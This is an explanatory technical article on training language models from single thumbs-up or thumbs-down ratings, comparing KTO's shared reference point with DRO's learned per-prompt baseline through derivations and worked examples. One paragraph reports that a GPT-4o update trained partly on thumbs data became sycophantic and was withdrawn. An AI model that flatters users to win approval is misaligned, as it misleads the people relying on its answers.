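# Shared reference points and learned value baselines for training language models on unpaired thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback

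## Why single ratings need a baseline

Developers usually train a chat model first to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and finally adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. In most published work on the last stage, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Users of a chat product mostly give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single response instead. Because this rating doesn't compare the response with another, the training method has to supply a baseline, which is a standard to measure the response against.

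Two methods supply this baseline differently. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which measures every response in a small batch against one shared number. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) proposed direct reward optimization (DRO), which trains a second neural network to predict a separate baseline for each prompt.

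### What a rating contains

A preference pair contains a prompt, two responses, and a label for the one the annotator preferred, while a thumbs record contains a prompt, one response, and a label. The toy example in Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, a documentation page for the open-source training library TRL, has the prompt "The sky is", the completion "blue." and the label True. Production records are longer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built theirs from traffic to Meta's chatbot. Each record holds up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a yes-or-no label for whether the user attached a heart emoji to the response.

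The two kinds of label also differ in meaning. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on learning from human feedback, that the preferred answer in a pair is only better than the alternative shown. Both answers may be wrong. A thumbs-up rates one response on its own. This difference matters because researchers often create ratings by splitting pairs. TRL does this automatically, marking the chosen response True and the rejected one False. Ethayarajh and colleagues did it for most of their experiments and called the assumption behind it naive, since two poor answers then yield one "good" example. Ratings can rarely be turned into pairs, because they usually apply to responses to different prompts, such as a recipe request and a tax question.

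Chat products collect single ratings mainly because they show one response at a time. To collect a pair, the product has to generate two responses and make the user read both. ChatGPT has sometimes done this, and Lambert shows an example from his own use in which the two responses were so similar in content that the choice was mostly noise. The alternative is to pay annotators, and Lambert calls a six-week contract of about $500,000 small. Richemond and colleagues add that comparisons get harder as models improve, because annotators have to tell two strong answers apart.

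Single ratings are easy to give, but few users give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. Every response had thumbs buttons, and the developers used them on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that users had put hearts on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. There was still enough traffic for a training set of a million examples, most of them responses that got no heart.

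User ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that included a new training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs data, along with several other changes, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the signal as often useful but prone to favour agreeable responses. No choice of baseline corrects for this, since KTO and DRO both take the label as given.

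### Unpaired, one response per prompt, imbalanced

Three properties of such data are easily confused. Data are *unpaired* when each record holds one response and no label compares two responses to the same prompt. Data have *one response per prompt* when they are unpaired and no prompt appears more than once. Data are *imbalanced* when one label is much more common than the other, either overall or within some kinds of prompt.

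Splitting n preference pairs, each with its own prompt, produces 2n single ratings. These ratings are unpaired, but every prompt appears twice, once with each label, so the data are perfectly balanced and anyone can recover the comparison by matching the two records. The data on which Richemond and colleagues tested DRO are unpaired in a similarly loose sense. They split UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with scored responses, into single records, several of which can share a prompt.

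Ethayarajh and colleagues created the strict case by keeping exactly one response for each prompt, which removed 72% of the training data from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations. Production logs are close to the strict case without pruning, because a prompt that includes ten turns of conversation will hardly ever recur. Good results on split pairs are therefore weak evidence about how well a method will work on production logs.

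To test imbalance separately, the same group discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses from split pairs, leaving as few as one positive example for every ten negative ones. They created this imbalance by random deletion, whereas in a live product it depends on which users choose to leave ratings. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) separates the quality of responses from the chance that a user rates them. Its default assumptions centre on satisfied users leaving a rating about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users doing so two and a half times as often. If half of all responses are good, 3.5% of interactions get a thumbs-up and 8.75% get a thumbs-down, so fewer than three in ten ratings are positive. The skew can also differ by topic. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and what they call AI bonding, so positive labels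 are far more common for some prompts than for others.

### The objective behind both methods

The *policy*, written π(y|x), is the language model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability. The *reference policy*, π_ref(y|x), is a frozen copy of the model it started from. For any response, the *log ratio* is

log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

with natural logarithms throughout. It is zero where training has changed nothing, positive where the response has become more likely, and negative where it has become less likely. A response whose probability has doubled has a log ratio of 0.693. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this quantity the implied reward. The *KL divergence* is the average log ratio over responses that the policy itself generates. It is zero when policy and reference agree and grows as they separate.

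Write r(x,y) for the reward of a response, for instance 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The standard objective is to find the policy that maximises

average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where τ is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who write β for this price, give two reasons for charging it. Estimated rewards are only accurate for text like the text people judged, and a policy that pursues reward without restraint can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

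This problem has an exact solution, the KL-regularised optimum:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ)

In words, take the reference probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by whatever number makes the results add to one. That number, Z(x), is the *partition function*. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, goes through the derivation line by line. Its main step is to add and subtract log Z(x), after which the objective for a single prompt becomes

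τ log Z(x) − τ × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy and τ log Z(x) is the best attainable score, which we call V*(x).

An example small enough to check by hand has one prompt and two possible responses. Each response has a reference probability of 0.5, the rewards are 1 and 0, and τ = 1.

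| Response | π_ref | Reward | π_ref × exp(reward) | π* | Log ratio at π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.731 | 0.380 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.269 | −0.620 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 1.859, and dividing by it gives the probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. V* is log 1.859, or 0.620. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.731 and a KL divergence of 0.111, so its score is 0.620, which matches V*. A policy that stays at the reference scores 0.5. One that always answers A gets the full reward of 1 but has a KL penalty of 0.693, so it scores 0.307.

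### Why two responses cancel Z and one does not

Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the identity on which the rest of the subject turns:

r(x,y) = τ log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + V*(x)

For response A this gives 1 = 0.380 + 0.620, and for B it gives 0 = −0.620 + 0.620. The correct log ratio for a response is therefore its reward minus the baseline V*(x), divided by τ. This baseline follows from the objective. Without it, setting each log ratio equal to the reward would require a probability of 1.359 for A and 0.5 for B. No policy can have these probabilities, because they add up to Z = 1.859 instead of 1.

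Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues note that estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation even with a learned reward model to score responses. Estimating it from a feedback log is harder still, since the log has a reward only for the response the user saw.

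Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids the problem by subtraction. V*(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it is the same for both members of a pair:

r(x,A) − r(x,B) = τ × (log ratio of A − log ratio of B)

In the example, 1 − 0 = 0.380 − (−0.620), and the 0.620 cancels. DPO then uses the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B is σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. That probability depends only on the difference in rewards, so DPO can train the policy to make the observed preferences likely without estimating Z. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues prove that the preferences and the optimal policy stay the same when the reward changes by any amount that depends only on the prompt. Pairs therefore contain no information about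 how good a prompt's responses are in absolute terms, and DPO does not need that information.

With only one response, there is no second equation to subtract. A thumbs-up on A gives one equation, 1 = log ratio + V(x), with two unknowns. A log ratio of 0.380 with a baseline of 0.620 satisfies it, and so does a log ratio of zero with a baseline of 1. The first solution is correct here, but the second would be correct for a prompt whose two available responses are both good, because both rewards would be 1, V* would be 1, and the optimal policy would be the reference policy. Two responses can therefore start with the same probability and both receive a thumbs-up, yet the correct update raises the probability of one by almost half and leaves the other unchanged.

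Going back to comparing responses avoids the need for this kind of baseline. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on their heart data, had the policy write four candidate answers to each prompt, and updated it on the selected one. This requires a separate reward model and repeated sampling from the policy during training, which is slow and compute-intensive for large models. KTO and DRO train directly on the logged responses, without a reward model or fresh samples, so they need a value to use in place of V*(x).

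### One number or one per prompt

KTO's baseline is a shared reference point. KTO estimates it from the policy's current drift away from the reference policy and applies it to every example in the same microbatch (the handful of examples the hardware processes together). DRO's baseline is V(x), the output of a network trained alongside the policy. Richemond and colleagues say KTO assumes that the partition function Z(x) is constant across the batch, and they argue that KTO's simplifying assumptions bias it towards suboptimal policies. They argue that Z(x) does not cancel for single responses, so the method has to learn it.

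Ethayarajh and colleagues take their reference point from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting level. It represents what a person would expect from the model in general and was not intended as an estimate of Z(x). They observe that the implied reward of the optimal policy differs from the true reward by exactly β log Z(x), in their notation, and that a prompt-specific shift of this kind leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That is correct about reward functions, but the shift no longer cancels when a loss compares single responses with one number for all prompts.

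With rewards of 0 and 1 and τ = 1, V*(x) ranges from 0 for a prompt on which every response fails to 1 for a prompt on which every response succeeds, so a constant baseline must be wrong for some prompts. How much harm this does depends on how widely V*(x) varies across the prompts people send, and on whether a network trained on each prompt only once can predict V*(x) better than a constant would.

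## The case for one shared reference point

KTO defines a separate reference point for each prompt but estimates a single one for each microbatch, because estimating one for every prompt would be too slow.

### From gambles to log ratios

Offer someone a gamble that pays $100 with 80% probability and nothing otherwise, and they may prefer a sure $60, although the gamble pays $80 on average. Prospect theory, from which KTO takes its reference point, explains such choices by the way people value gains and losses. Each further dollar of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to the choices people made in experiments with monetary gambles:

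v(z) = (z − z₀)^α when z ≥ z₀

v(z) = −λ (z₀ − z)^α when z < z₀

Here z is the outcome and z₀ is the reference point. The median participant had α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With these values and a reference point of zero, a gain of $100 is worth 57.5 and a loss of $100 is worth −129.5.

Ethayarajh and colleagues carried this over to language models by treating a response's log ratio as the outcome. Training should move the log ratio of a thumbs-up response above the reference point and that of a thumbs-down response below it. DPO already fits this description, because its reference point for the preferred response is the log ratio of the rejected response to the same prompt. Single ratings come with no rejected response, so Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a response against everything the model might have written. KTO's reference point is therefore the average log ratio over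 the policy's own responses, which is the KL divergence.

They call losses of this general form human-aware losses, and they tested the family before designing KTO. On seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, they compared two members of the family, DPO and an offline variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), with two methods outside it. Both members did at least as well as the other two methods at every size, though the gap was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. The PPO variant used only rewards of +1 and −1, yet it matched DPO on every model except the largest, which suggested that thumbs data might be enough. However, these results give little guidance on which reference point to use. In the revised paper's proof, PPO's loss qualifies as human-aware with a reference point of exactly zero.

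KTO also leaves out prospect theory's second function, which accounts for how people overweight rare, extreme outcomes. Ethayarajh and colleagues dropped it because users never see the whole range of responses a model could give. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), which shares two authors with the KTO paper, models this distortion by clipping each token's log ratio and regularly replacing the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained. On instruction-following, training on freshly sampled responses had given win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of training on a fixed dataset. With both changes, training on the fixed dataset closed that gap.

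### The loss

The original value function is hard to train with. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the exponent α makes optimisation numerically unstable. The slope of (z − z₀)^0.88 is infinite at the reference point, and that is where every response starts, because before training all log ratios are zero and so is the KL divergence. They replaced the formula with the sigmoid σ, which has a similar S-shape, steepest at the reference point and flatter on either side, but a finite slope everywhere. Writing r for the log ratio of a response, the loss is

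loss = average over the data of [λ_y − v(x,y)]

v(x,y) = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) for a thumbs-up

v(x,y) = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a thumbs-down

The weight λ_D applies to desirable responses and λ_U to undesirable ones, and λ_y is whichever matches the label. Subtracting the value from λ_y only keeps the loss from going negative. β sets how quickly the value levels off away from the reference point. The KTO paper describes β as a degree of risk aversion, but one that in practice works much like DPO's β, which limits how far the policy drifts. The paper uses 0.1 for most experiments and recommends 0.01 to 0.1 for larger models that have already been fine-tuned, and 0.1 to 1 for smaller models that go straight to KTO.

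Both λ weights default to 1, so most people would run KTO without loss aversion. The weights also work differently from Tversky and Kahneman's λ, which multiplies any outcome below the reference point. A thumbs-up response whose log ratio is still below z₀ counts as a loss in their sense, but KTO gives it the same λ_D as any other thumbs-up. The KTO paper justifies this by the expectation that training will end with every thumbs-up response above the reference point and every thumbs-down response below it. The main practical use of the weights is to correct for imbalanced labels.

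The default loss therefore keeps only the reference point and the S-shaped curve from prospect theory. The curve comes from work on how people value money, and Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that people's sense of how good a text is almost certainly follows a different function.

### Estimating the reference point

The revised paper defines z₀ as the KL divergence for the prompt at hand. An earlier draft wrote the averaging over several prompts into the loss itself, and the authors have since moved it into the description of the estimator. The distinction matters, because a true KL divergence for each prompt would remove the partition function. At the KL-regularised optimum, a response's log ratio is its reward minus V*(x), divided by τ. The KL divergence is the average of these log ratios, so it equals the policy's average reward minus V*(x), divided by τ. Subtracting one from the other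 cancels V*(x):

log ratio − KL = (reward − average reward) / τ

In the two-response example from the previous section, response A's log-ratio of 0.380 minus the KL divergence of 0.111 is 0.269, which equals its reward of 1 minus the average reward of 0.731. KTO loses this cancellation because it shares one reference point across prompts.

Cost is the reason for sharing. An honest estimate of the KL divergence for a prompt requires sampling responses from the policy at every step, and sampling is slow. KTO instead reuses the m responses already in the microbatch:

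1. Pair each prompt with the next example's response, so that x₁ goes with y₂, x₂ with y₃, and the last prompt with y₁.
2. Compute the log ratio of each mismatched pair.
3. Average these log ratios.
4. If the average is negative, replace it with zero.
5. Use the result as z₀ for every example in the microbatch, and treat it as a constant when computing the gradient.

As a formula, with the index wrapping round at the end:

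ẑ₀ = max(0, (1/m) Σ log [ π(y_{i+1}|x_i) / π_ref(y_{i+1}|x_i) ])

The simplest alternative would be to average the log ratios of responses paired with their own prompts. KTO doesn't do this because datasets often contain responses picked as clear examples of good or bad, whose log ratios are unusually large in one direction or the other. KTO replaces negative averages with zero because a true KL divergence cannot be negative. This makes the estimate less noisy but biases it upwards. KTO also treats z₀ as a constant because this makes training more stable.

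They also admit a bias in the other direction. A policy may learn to give an undesirable response less probability after any prompt, which lowers the mismatched log ratios and makes the estimate too low. A more basic problem is that the KL divergence is an average over what the policy actually writes, and the mismatched pairs are not. A pair might show how much training has changed the probability of a lasagne recipe as the answer to a tax question, which neither model would ever write. If training greatly improves the answers to tax questions but leaves the recipe's probability unchanged, the true divergence on tax prompts rises and the estimate doesn't. The estimator probably detects changes of tone, length and format that carry over between prompts better than changes specific to one kind of prompt.

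Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the biased estimate by pointing out that a person's reference point would be biased too. They cite the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge by whatever comes easily to mind, and suggest that people would give too much weight to responses they had recently rated. The parallel is loose, because in a production log the ratings in a microbatch usually come from different users, who never saw one another's responses.

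The authors sometimes set z₀ to zero instead of estimating it. They allow this when developers have first fine-tuned the model on the same responses that KTO will treat as desirable, and then use that model as the reference policy. Because the model has already learned the good responses, KTO mostly spreads out the probability the model had placed on bad ones, and the estimate soon falls close to zero. The authors consider the estimate necessary without such fine-tuning, or when the fine-tuning data came from elsewhere.

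Some developers drop the reference point for other reasons. *LaneRoPE* (2026), a method that lets a model write several solutions in parallel while each draws on the others, trains with KTO at β = 0.1 and no reference point. The paper cites the extra computation and the closeness of the starting model to the one that generated the data. The second reason is weaker than the condition Ethayarajh and colleagues set, because it concerns where the policy starts, while z₀ is meant to track how far the policy then moves. Hugging Face also offers a related loss for unpaired data in its TRL library. This loss has no KL term, and Hugging Face recommends it when the desirable responses are better than what the model would write by default.

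### One microbatch by hand

Take four examples, two with a thumbs-up and two with a thumbs-down, and set β = 0.1 and both λ weights to 1. Suppose that the mismatched pairs have these log ratios:

- x₁ with y₂: −5
- x₂ with y₃: 2
- x₃ with y₄: 8
- x₄ with y₁: 11

The four log ratios add up to 16, so their average is 4 and z₀ = 4. If the last one had been −11 instead of 11, the average would have been −1.5 and z₀ would have been zero, because z₀ can't be negative. Log ratios of this size are modest for long responses, since a value of 14 on a 200-token response means an average change of only 0.07 per token.

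Each response's log ratio with its own prompt now gives its value, its loss and its weight in the gradient:

| Example | Label | Log ratio | Input to σ | Value | Loss | Gradient weight | Weight if z₀ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | 14 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.0197 | 0.0159 |
| 2 | down | −11 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.182 | 0.0149 | 0.0187 |
| 3 | up | 1 | −0.3 | 0.426 | 0.574 | 0.0244 | 0.0249 |
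| 4 | down | 9 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.0235 | 0.0206 |

For example 1, the log ratio is 10 above the reference point. Multiplying by β gives 1.0, and σ(1.0) = 0.731. The training step then raises the log probability of the response with weight

λ_D × β × σ × (1 − σ) = 1 × 0.1 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.0197

This weight is largest, at 0.025, for a response exactly at the reference point, and it shrinks with distance on either side.

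The reference point z₀ appears in the gradient only through this weight, so a thumbs-up pushes the response's probability up and a thumbs-down pushes it down, whatever z₀ is. In the table, moving z₀ from 0 to 4 makes the push on example 1 about 24% stronger and the push on example 2 about 20% weaker. When the estimated drift is large, KTO keeps pushing up good responses that are already much more likely than under the reference model, and pushes less on bad responses that are already much less likely.

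Ethayarajh and colleagues go further, arguing that if the policy raises the log ratio of a good response by some blunt change that also raises the KL divergence, the loss doesn't improve, so the policy has to learn what in particular made the response good. The claim about the loss is easy to check, since adding 10 to example 1's log ratio and to all four mismatched ones leaves its distance from the reference point at 10 and its loss at 0.269. The conclusion about learning is harder to accept, because z₀ is a constant in the gradient, so nothing in the update penalises the blunt change itself. The same response gets the same push in the same direction at the next step.

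The example also shows how noisy the estimate can be. The four mismatched log ratios range from −5 to 11, and the standard error of their average is about 3.5, nearly as large as the average itself. So the same thumbs-up response would get a somewhat different weight in another microbatch. An error of 3.5 shifts the sigmoid's input by 0.35 at β = 0.1, which is tolerable, but by almost 1.8 at β = 0.5.

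### Training without the reference point

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the reference point by fixing it at zero. They trained Zephyr-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that had been fine-tuned but had no preference training, for one pass over UltraFeedback. The model's fine-tuning data came from a different collection, so by their own rule, estimating the reference point is necessary here.

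| Benchmark | Before KTO | KTO with z₀ = 0 | Standard KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 49.5 | 53.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 46.3 | 49.0 | 52.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.7 | 30.9 |
| TydiQA (multilingual questions) | 36.3 | 29.0 | 31.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 6.4 | 12.1 | 12.5 |

Standard KTO scores higher than training with a zero reference point on all six benchmarks, but clearly so on only three. Training with a zero reference point achieves 10.5 of the 14.5 points that KTO adds on GSM8K, but less than half of KTO's gain on BIG-Bench Hard.

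The GSM8K difference is also uncertain. The scores have no error bars, and all the GSM8K scores in this comparison are multiples of half a point, which suggests that the evaluation used 200 questions rather than the full test set of 1,319. If so, the four-point difference is eight questions, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

The experiment compares a shared reference point with none, not with a separate baseline for each prompt, so it doesn't test the difference between KTO and DRO. The dataset would also have been a weak test of that difference, because its ratings came from split preference pairs. By its labels, no prompt looked easier than any other, so a baseline that varied by prompt would have had little to learn.

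### What it costs to run

KTO's estimate requires one additional forward pass over the mismatched pairs, with no weight updates. KTO trains only the policy. Like DPO, it keeps the frozen reference policy in memory, but a batch of m single responses uses half as much memory as a batch of m pairs.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested a version of KTO without the reference policy, by assuming that the policy gives every response the same probability. With λ_D raised to 1.75, this version scored 47.5 on GSM8K and 51.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, below standard KTO on both. It was also more sensitive to λ_D, losing several points when they set it to 1.5 or 2.

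A microbatch needs at least two examples because each response must be paired with another example's prompt. This can be a constraint for large models, which developers often train one example at a time to save memory, adding up the gradients before each update. Hugging Face recommends at least four examples per step and warns that adding up gradients over many small microbatches doesn't fix a poor KL estimate. TRL also has to read the data in a fixed order to keep the mismatched pairs stable.

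The absolute amount of compute can be small. In Hugging Face's demonstration, training a model with half a billion parameters on a public KTO dataset takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors. Finding good settings may take more compute than a single run. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that results depend more on the learning rate than on any other setting, and they suggest starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the usual rate for DPO. Hugging Face advises staying at or below 10⁻⁶ for most models when β is 0.1.

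### Finer feedback, same kind of reference point

Some recent work keeps KTO's reference point and improves the labels. When one faulty function makes a program fail its tests, the whole program gets a single thumbs-down, and KTO lowers the probability of the correct functions too. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) adapted an earlier variant of KTO, which labels each step of a mathematical solution, to code. They had a strong code model divide known solutions into functions and write tests for each one. The model in training then filled in the function bodies, and the researchers ran the tests to label each function as well as the whole program.

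The loss adds two KTO losses together. One is the usual loss for the whole program, with its usual reference point. The other treats each function as a small response. It sums the log ratio over that function's tokens and uses the KL divergence over the same kind of span as its reference point.

The gains over plain KTO are small and appear mainly on hard benchmarks. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the pass rate rose from 11.5% to 12.8% on BigCodeBench Hard and from 11.6% to 12.7% on LiveCodeBench. BigCodeBench Hard has 148 tasks, so the first gain is two more tasks solved. The method still stayed ahead of KTO on both benchmarks across three random seeds.

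The function labels look reliable. When Nechnech and colleagues replaced the functions labelled faulty in failing programs with correct versions, 74.9% of the programs passed. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%. The most useful labels contradicted the result for the whole program, such as a "faulty" label on a function in a program that had passed. Masking these labels lowered the score on BigCodeBench Hard to 11.5%, the same as plain KTO's.

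## The case for a learned baseline for each prompt

KTO shares one reference point across a microbatch because sampling new responses to every prompt is slow. DRO avoids the sampling by training a second network to predict a baseline from each prompt.

### From an identity to a loss

At the KL-regularised optimum, every prompt and response satisfy

r(x,y) − V*(x) = τ × log ratio

Richemond and colleagues turn this equation into a training objective. They replace the optimal policy with the policy in training, replace V*(x) with the network's output V(x), and square the gap between the two sides:

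loss = ½ × average of [ r(x,y) − V(x) − τ log ( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]²

The expression in square brackets is the *residual*. The average runs over the logged records. The *behaviour policy*, written μ, is the model or mixture of models that produced the logged responses. Training adjusts both networks to lower the loss. The reward can be any number, so DRO accepts graded scores as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

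In the earlier two-response example, the rewards are 1 and 0, and we assume the log contains both responses equally often. Before training, both log ratios are zero. If V is also zero, the residuals are 1 and 0 and the loss is 0.25. Raising V to 0.5 makes the residuals 0.5 and −0.5 and halves the loss to 0.125, the lowest loss any V can give without a change in the policy. The remaining error disappears only if the policy moves towards A. At the optimal probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, with V = 0.620, both residuals are zero and so is the loss. Because the best baseline rises from 0.5 to 0.620 as the policy improves, a network that only predicted the average reward for each prompt would end up too low.

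### What the theorem guarantees

The first theorem of Richemond and colleagues states that the optimal policy π* and V* together minimise this loss. They are the only minimum if, for every prompt, the behaviour policy and the reference policy can produce exactly the same set of responses. The proof is short:

1. The loss is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. At π* and V* every residual is zero, so the loss is zero.
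2. Suppose another policy and baseline also reach zero. Their residual must then be zero for every response the behaviour policy can write, and by the condition this covers every response the reference policy can write.
3. Rearranging the zero residual gives π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) / exp(V(x)/τ).
4. The probabilities add to one, so exp(V(x)/τ) must equal Z(x). The baseline is therefore V* and the policy is π*.

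Step 4 supplies the equation that a single rating doesn't provide, because a language model's probabilities add to one by construction. If the log ratios are correct up to an added constant that is the same for every response to a prompt, only one baseline is possible. Training doesn't require computing Z(x) or enforcing any link between the two networks.

Without the condition on the responses, the solution may not be unique. If the log contains A and never B, only A's equation remains, and many solutions satisfy it. For example, the loss is zero if the policy keeps A's probability at 0.5 with V = 1, raises it to 0.731 with V = 0.620, or raises it to 1 with V = 0.307. When a log has one response per prompt, each prompt taken alone has this problem, so DRO depends on what its networks learn from similar prompts, and the theorem guarantees nothing about that.

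### When the baseline is wrong

A trained network will never predict V*(x) exactly, so Richemond and colleagues also ask what a wrong baseline does to the policy. They hold V fixed and train the policy until the loss is as low as it can go. Call the result π_V. For any policy π, let V^π(x) be the baseline that fits it best, which is the average of r − τ × log ratio over the logged responses to that prompt. Their bound, for every response, is

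| log ( π_V(y|x) / π*(y|x) ) | ≤ (2/τ) × max over y of | (V^π_V(x) − V(x)) × (1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x)) |

The first factor inside the maximum is the error in the baseline. The second measures how far the trained policy has moved from the behaviour policy. If either is zero for every response, the policy is optimal. Because of the division by τ, the same error can do more damage when the penalty for leaving the reference policy is weak.

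Fixing V at several values in the two-response example gives these results:

| Fixed V | Final probability of A | Largest error in log probability | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.657 | 0.242 | 0.348 |
| 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.062 | 0.086 |
| 0.620 (correct) | 0.731 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.792 | 0.259 | 0.340 |

The policy stays too close to the reference when the baseline is too low and moves past the optimum when the baseline is too high. Using the average logged reward of 0.5 as the baseline does only modest harm here, lowering the result by less than two percentage points.

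For real models the bound is much looser, because π_V/μ is a ratio of probabilities for whole responses. If the reference policy generated the data, a log ratio of 14, which is modest for a long response, makes that ratio about 1.2 million. The bound is most useful for showing which quantities matter and when a shared baseline is good enough. Richemond and colleagues point out that a single constant would recover the optimal policy if V* were the same for every prompt.

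### One training step

Both networks learn from the same residual. The value network moves V(x) towards r − τ × log ratio. The policy update changes the response's log probability in proportion to τ times the residual, raising it if the residual is positive and lowering it if the residual is negative. The label alone therefore doesn't determine whether the response becomes more or less likely. With V = 0.620 and τ = 1, a thumbs-up response whose log ratio has reached 0.5 has a residual of 1 − 0.620 − 0.5 = −0.12, so the next step makes it less likely.

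Richemond and colleagues write the policy's gradient as two terms:

−τ × sum of [ (r − V) ∇ log π − (τ/2) ∇ (log ratio)² ]

The first term raises responses that beat the baseline and lowers those that fall short. The second pulls every log ratio back towards zero.

The factor τ scales the policy's gradient but not the value network's, so the two learn at different speeds. At τ = 0.1, the policy's gradient is ten times smaller than at τ = 1 for the same residual. Richemond and colleagues therefore multiply the policy's gradient by 1/τ and call the resulting algorithm DRO-V. They found that this worked better and suggest that the original loss is ill-conditioned, meaning it is much more sensitive to one network's parameters than to the other's.

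That explanation is uncertain because the factor is exactly 1 at their default of τ = 1. They also train with Adafactor, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which should cancel most of a constant factor. Anyone implementing the method should know that the printed algorithm has ½ in front of the squared term where the rescaled gradient has τ/2, so the two agree only at τ = 1.

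Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, object to DRO mainly because training two networks at once can be unstable. They argue that the value function is hard to approximate, that the networks are tightly coupled, and that errors in V bias the policy when the logged responses differ from those the policy would generate. The bound above supports the point about bias, but the evidence for instability is weaker. When Richemond and colleagues varied the value network's learning rate 50-fold, the trained model's win rate against its starting point stayed between 76.8% and 79.1%, with slightly higher win rates at faster learning rates. They ran that test on a single model size and dataset.

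### Why the baseline does more than reduce variance

In standard reinforcement learning, the policy trains on responses it has just written, and subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average. DRO trains on responses from an older policy or a different model, and in that case the choice of baseline changes the policy that training produces.

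The two-response example shows why. Let the policy be at the optimum, with probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, and consider A's logit, the raw score that the model converts into A's probability. A unit push on response A raises this logit by 0.269, and a unit push on response B lowers it by 0.731. If the policy writes the responses itself, the average effect is

0.731 × 0.269 − 0.269 × 0.731 = 0

so subtracting the same amount from both rewards changes nothing. If the responses come from the reference policy, half of them are A and half are B:

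0.5 × 0.269 − 0.5 × 0.731 = −0.231

Subtracting a baseline of 0.620 therefore adds 0.620 × 0.231 = 0.1433 to the push on A's logit. The rewards contribute 0.1345 and the squared penalty contributes −0.2778, so the three terms sum to zero and the policy stays at the optimum. Without the baseline, the net push is −0.1433, and A's probability falls to 0.657, as in the first row of the table.

Richemond and colleagues penalise the squared log ratio rather than the KL divergence because the two have different gradients on responses from another policy. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, tested this in a small tabular problem, using responses from the reference policy. A policy gradient with an ordinary KL penalty generally failed to reach the optimal policy, but a loss closely related to DRO's reached it.

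Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, prove a more general result about updates that push each response in proportion to its reward minus a prompt-dependent baseline. The result covers any weighting of the responses, with or without a KL term. Such an update leaves the optimal policy unchanged only under one of two conditions. The first is that it weights each response by the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the behaviour policy. This is impractical for language models because the ratio is a product over every token, so its variance typically grows exponentially with length. The second is that the update includes the KL term and a baseline that equals V*(x) at the optimum.

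This result strongly supports DRO's choice of baseline. It doesn't show that KTO fails, because KTO weights its updates through a sigmoid and so falls outside the class of updates that Cao and colleagues study. It also doesn't require a value network, because they obtain the baseline from several responses to each prompt.

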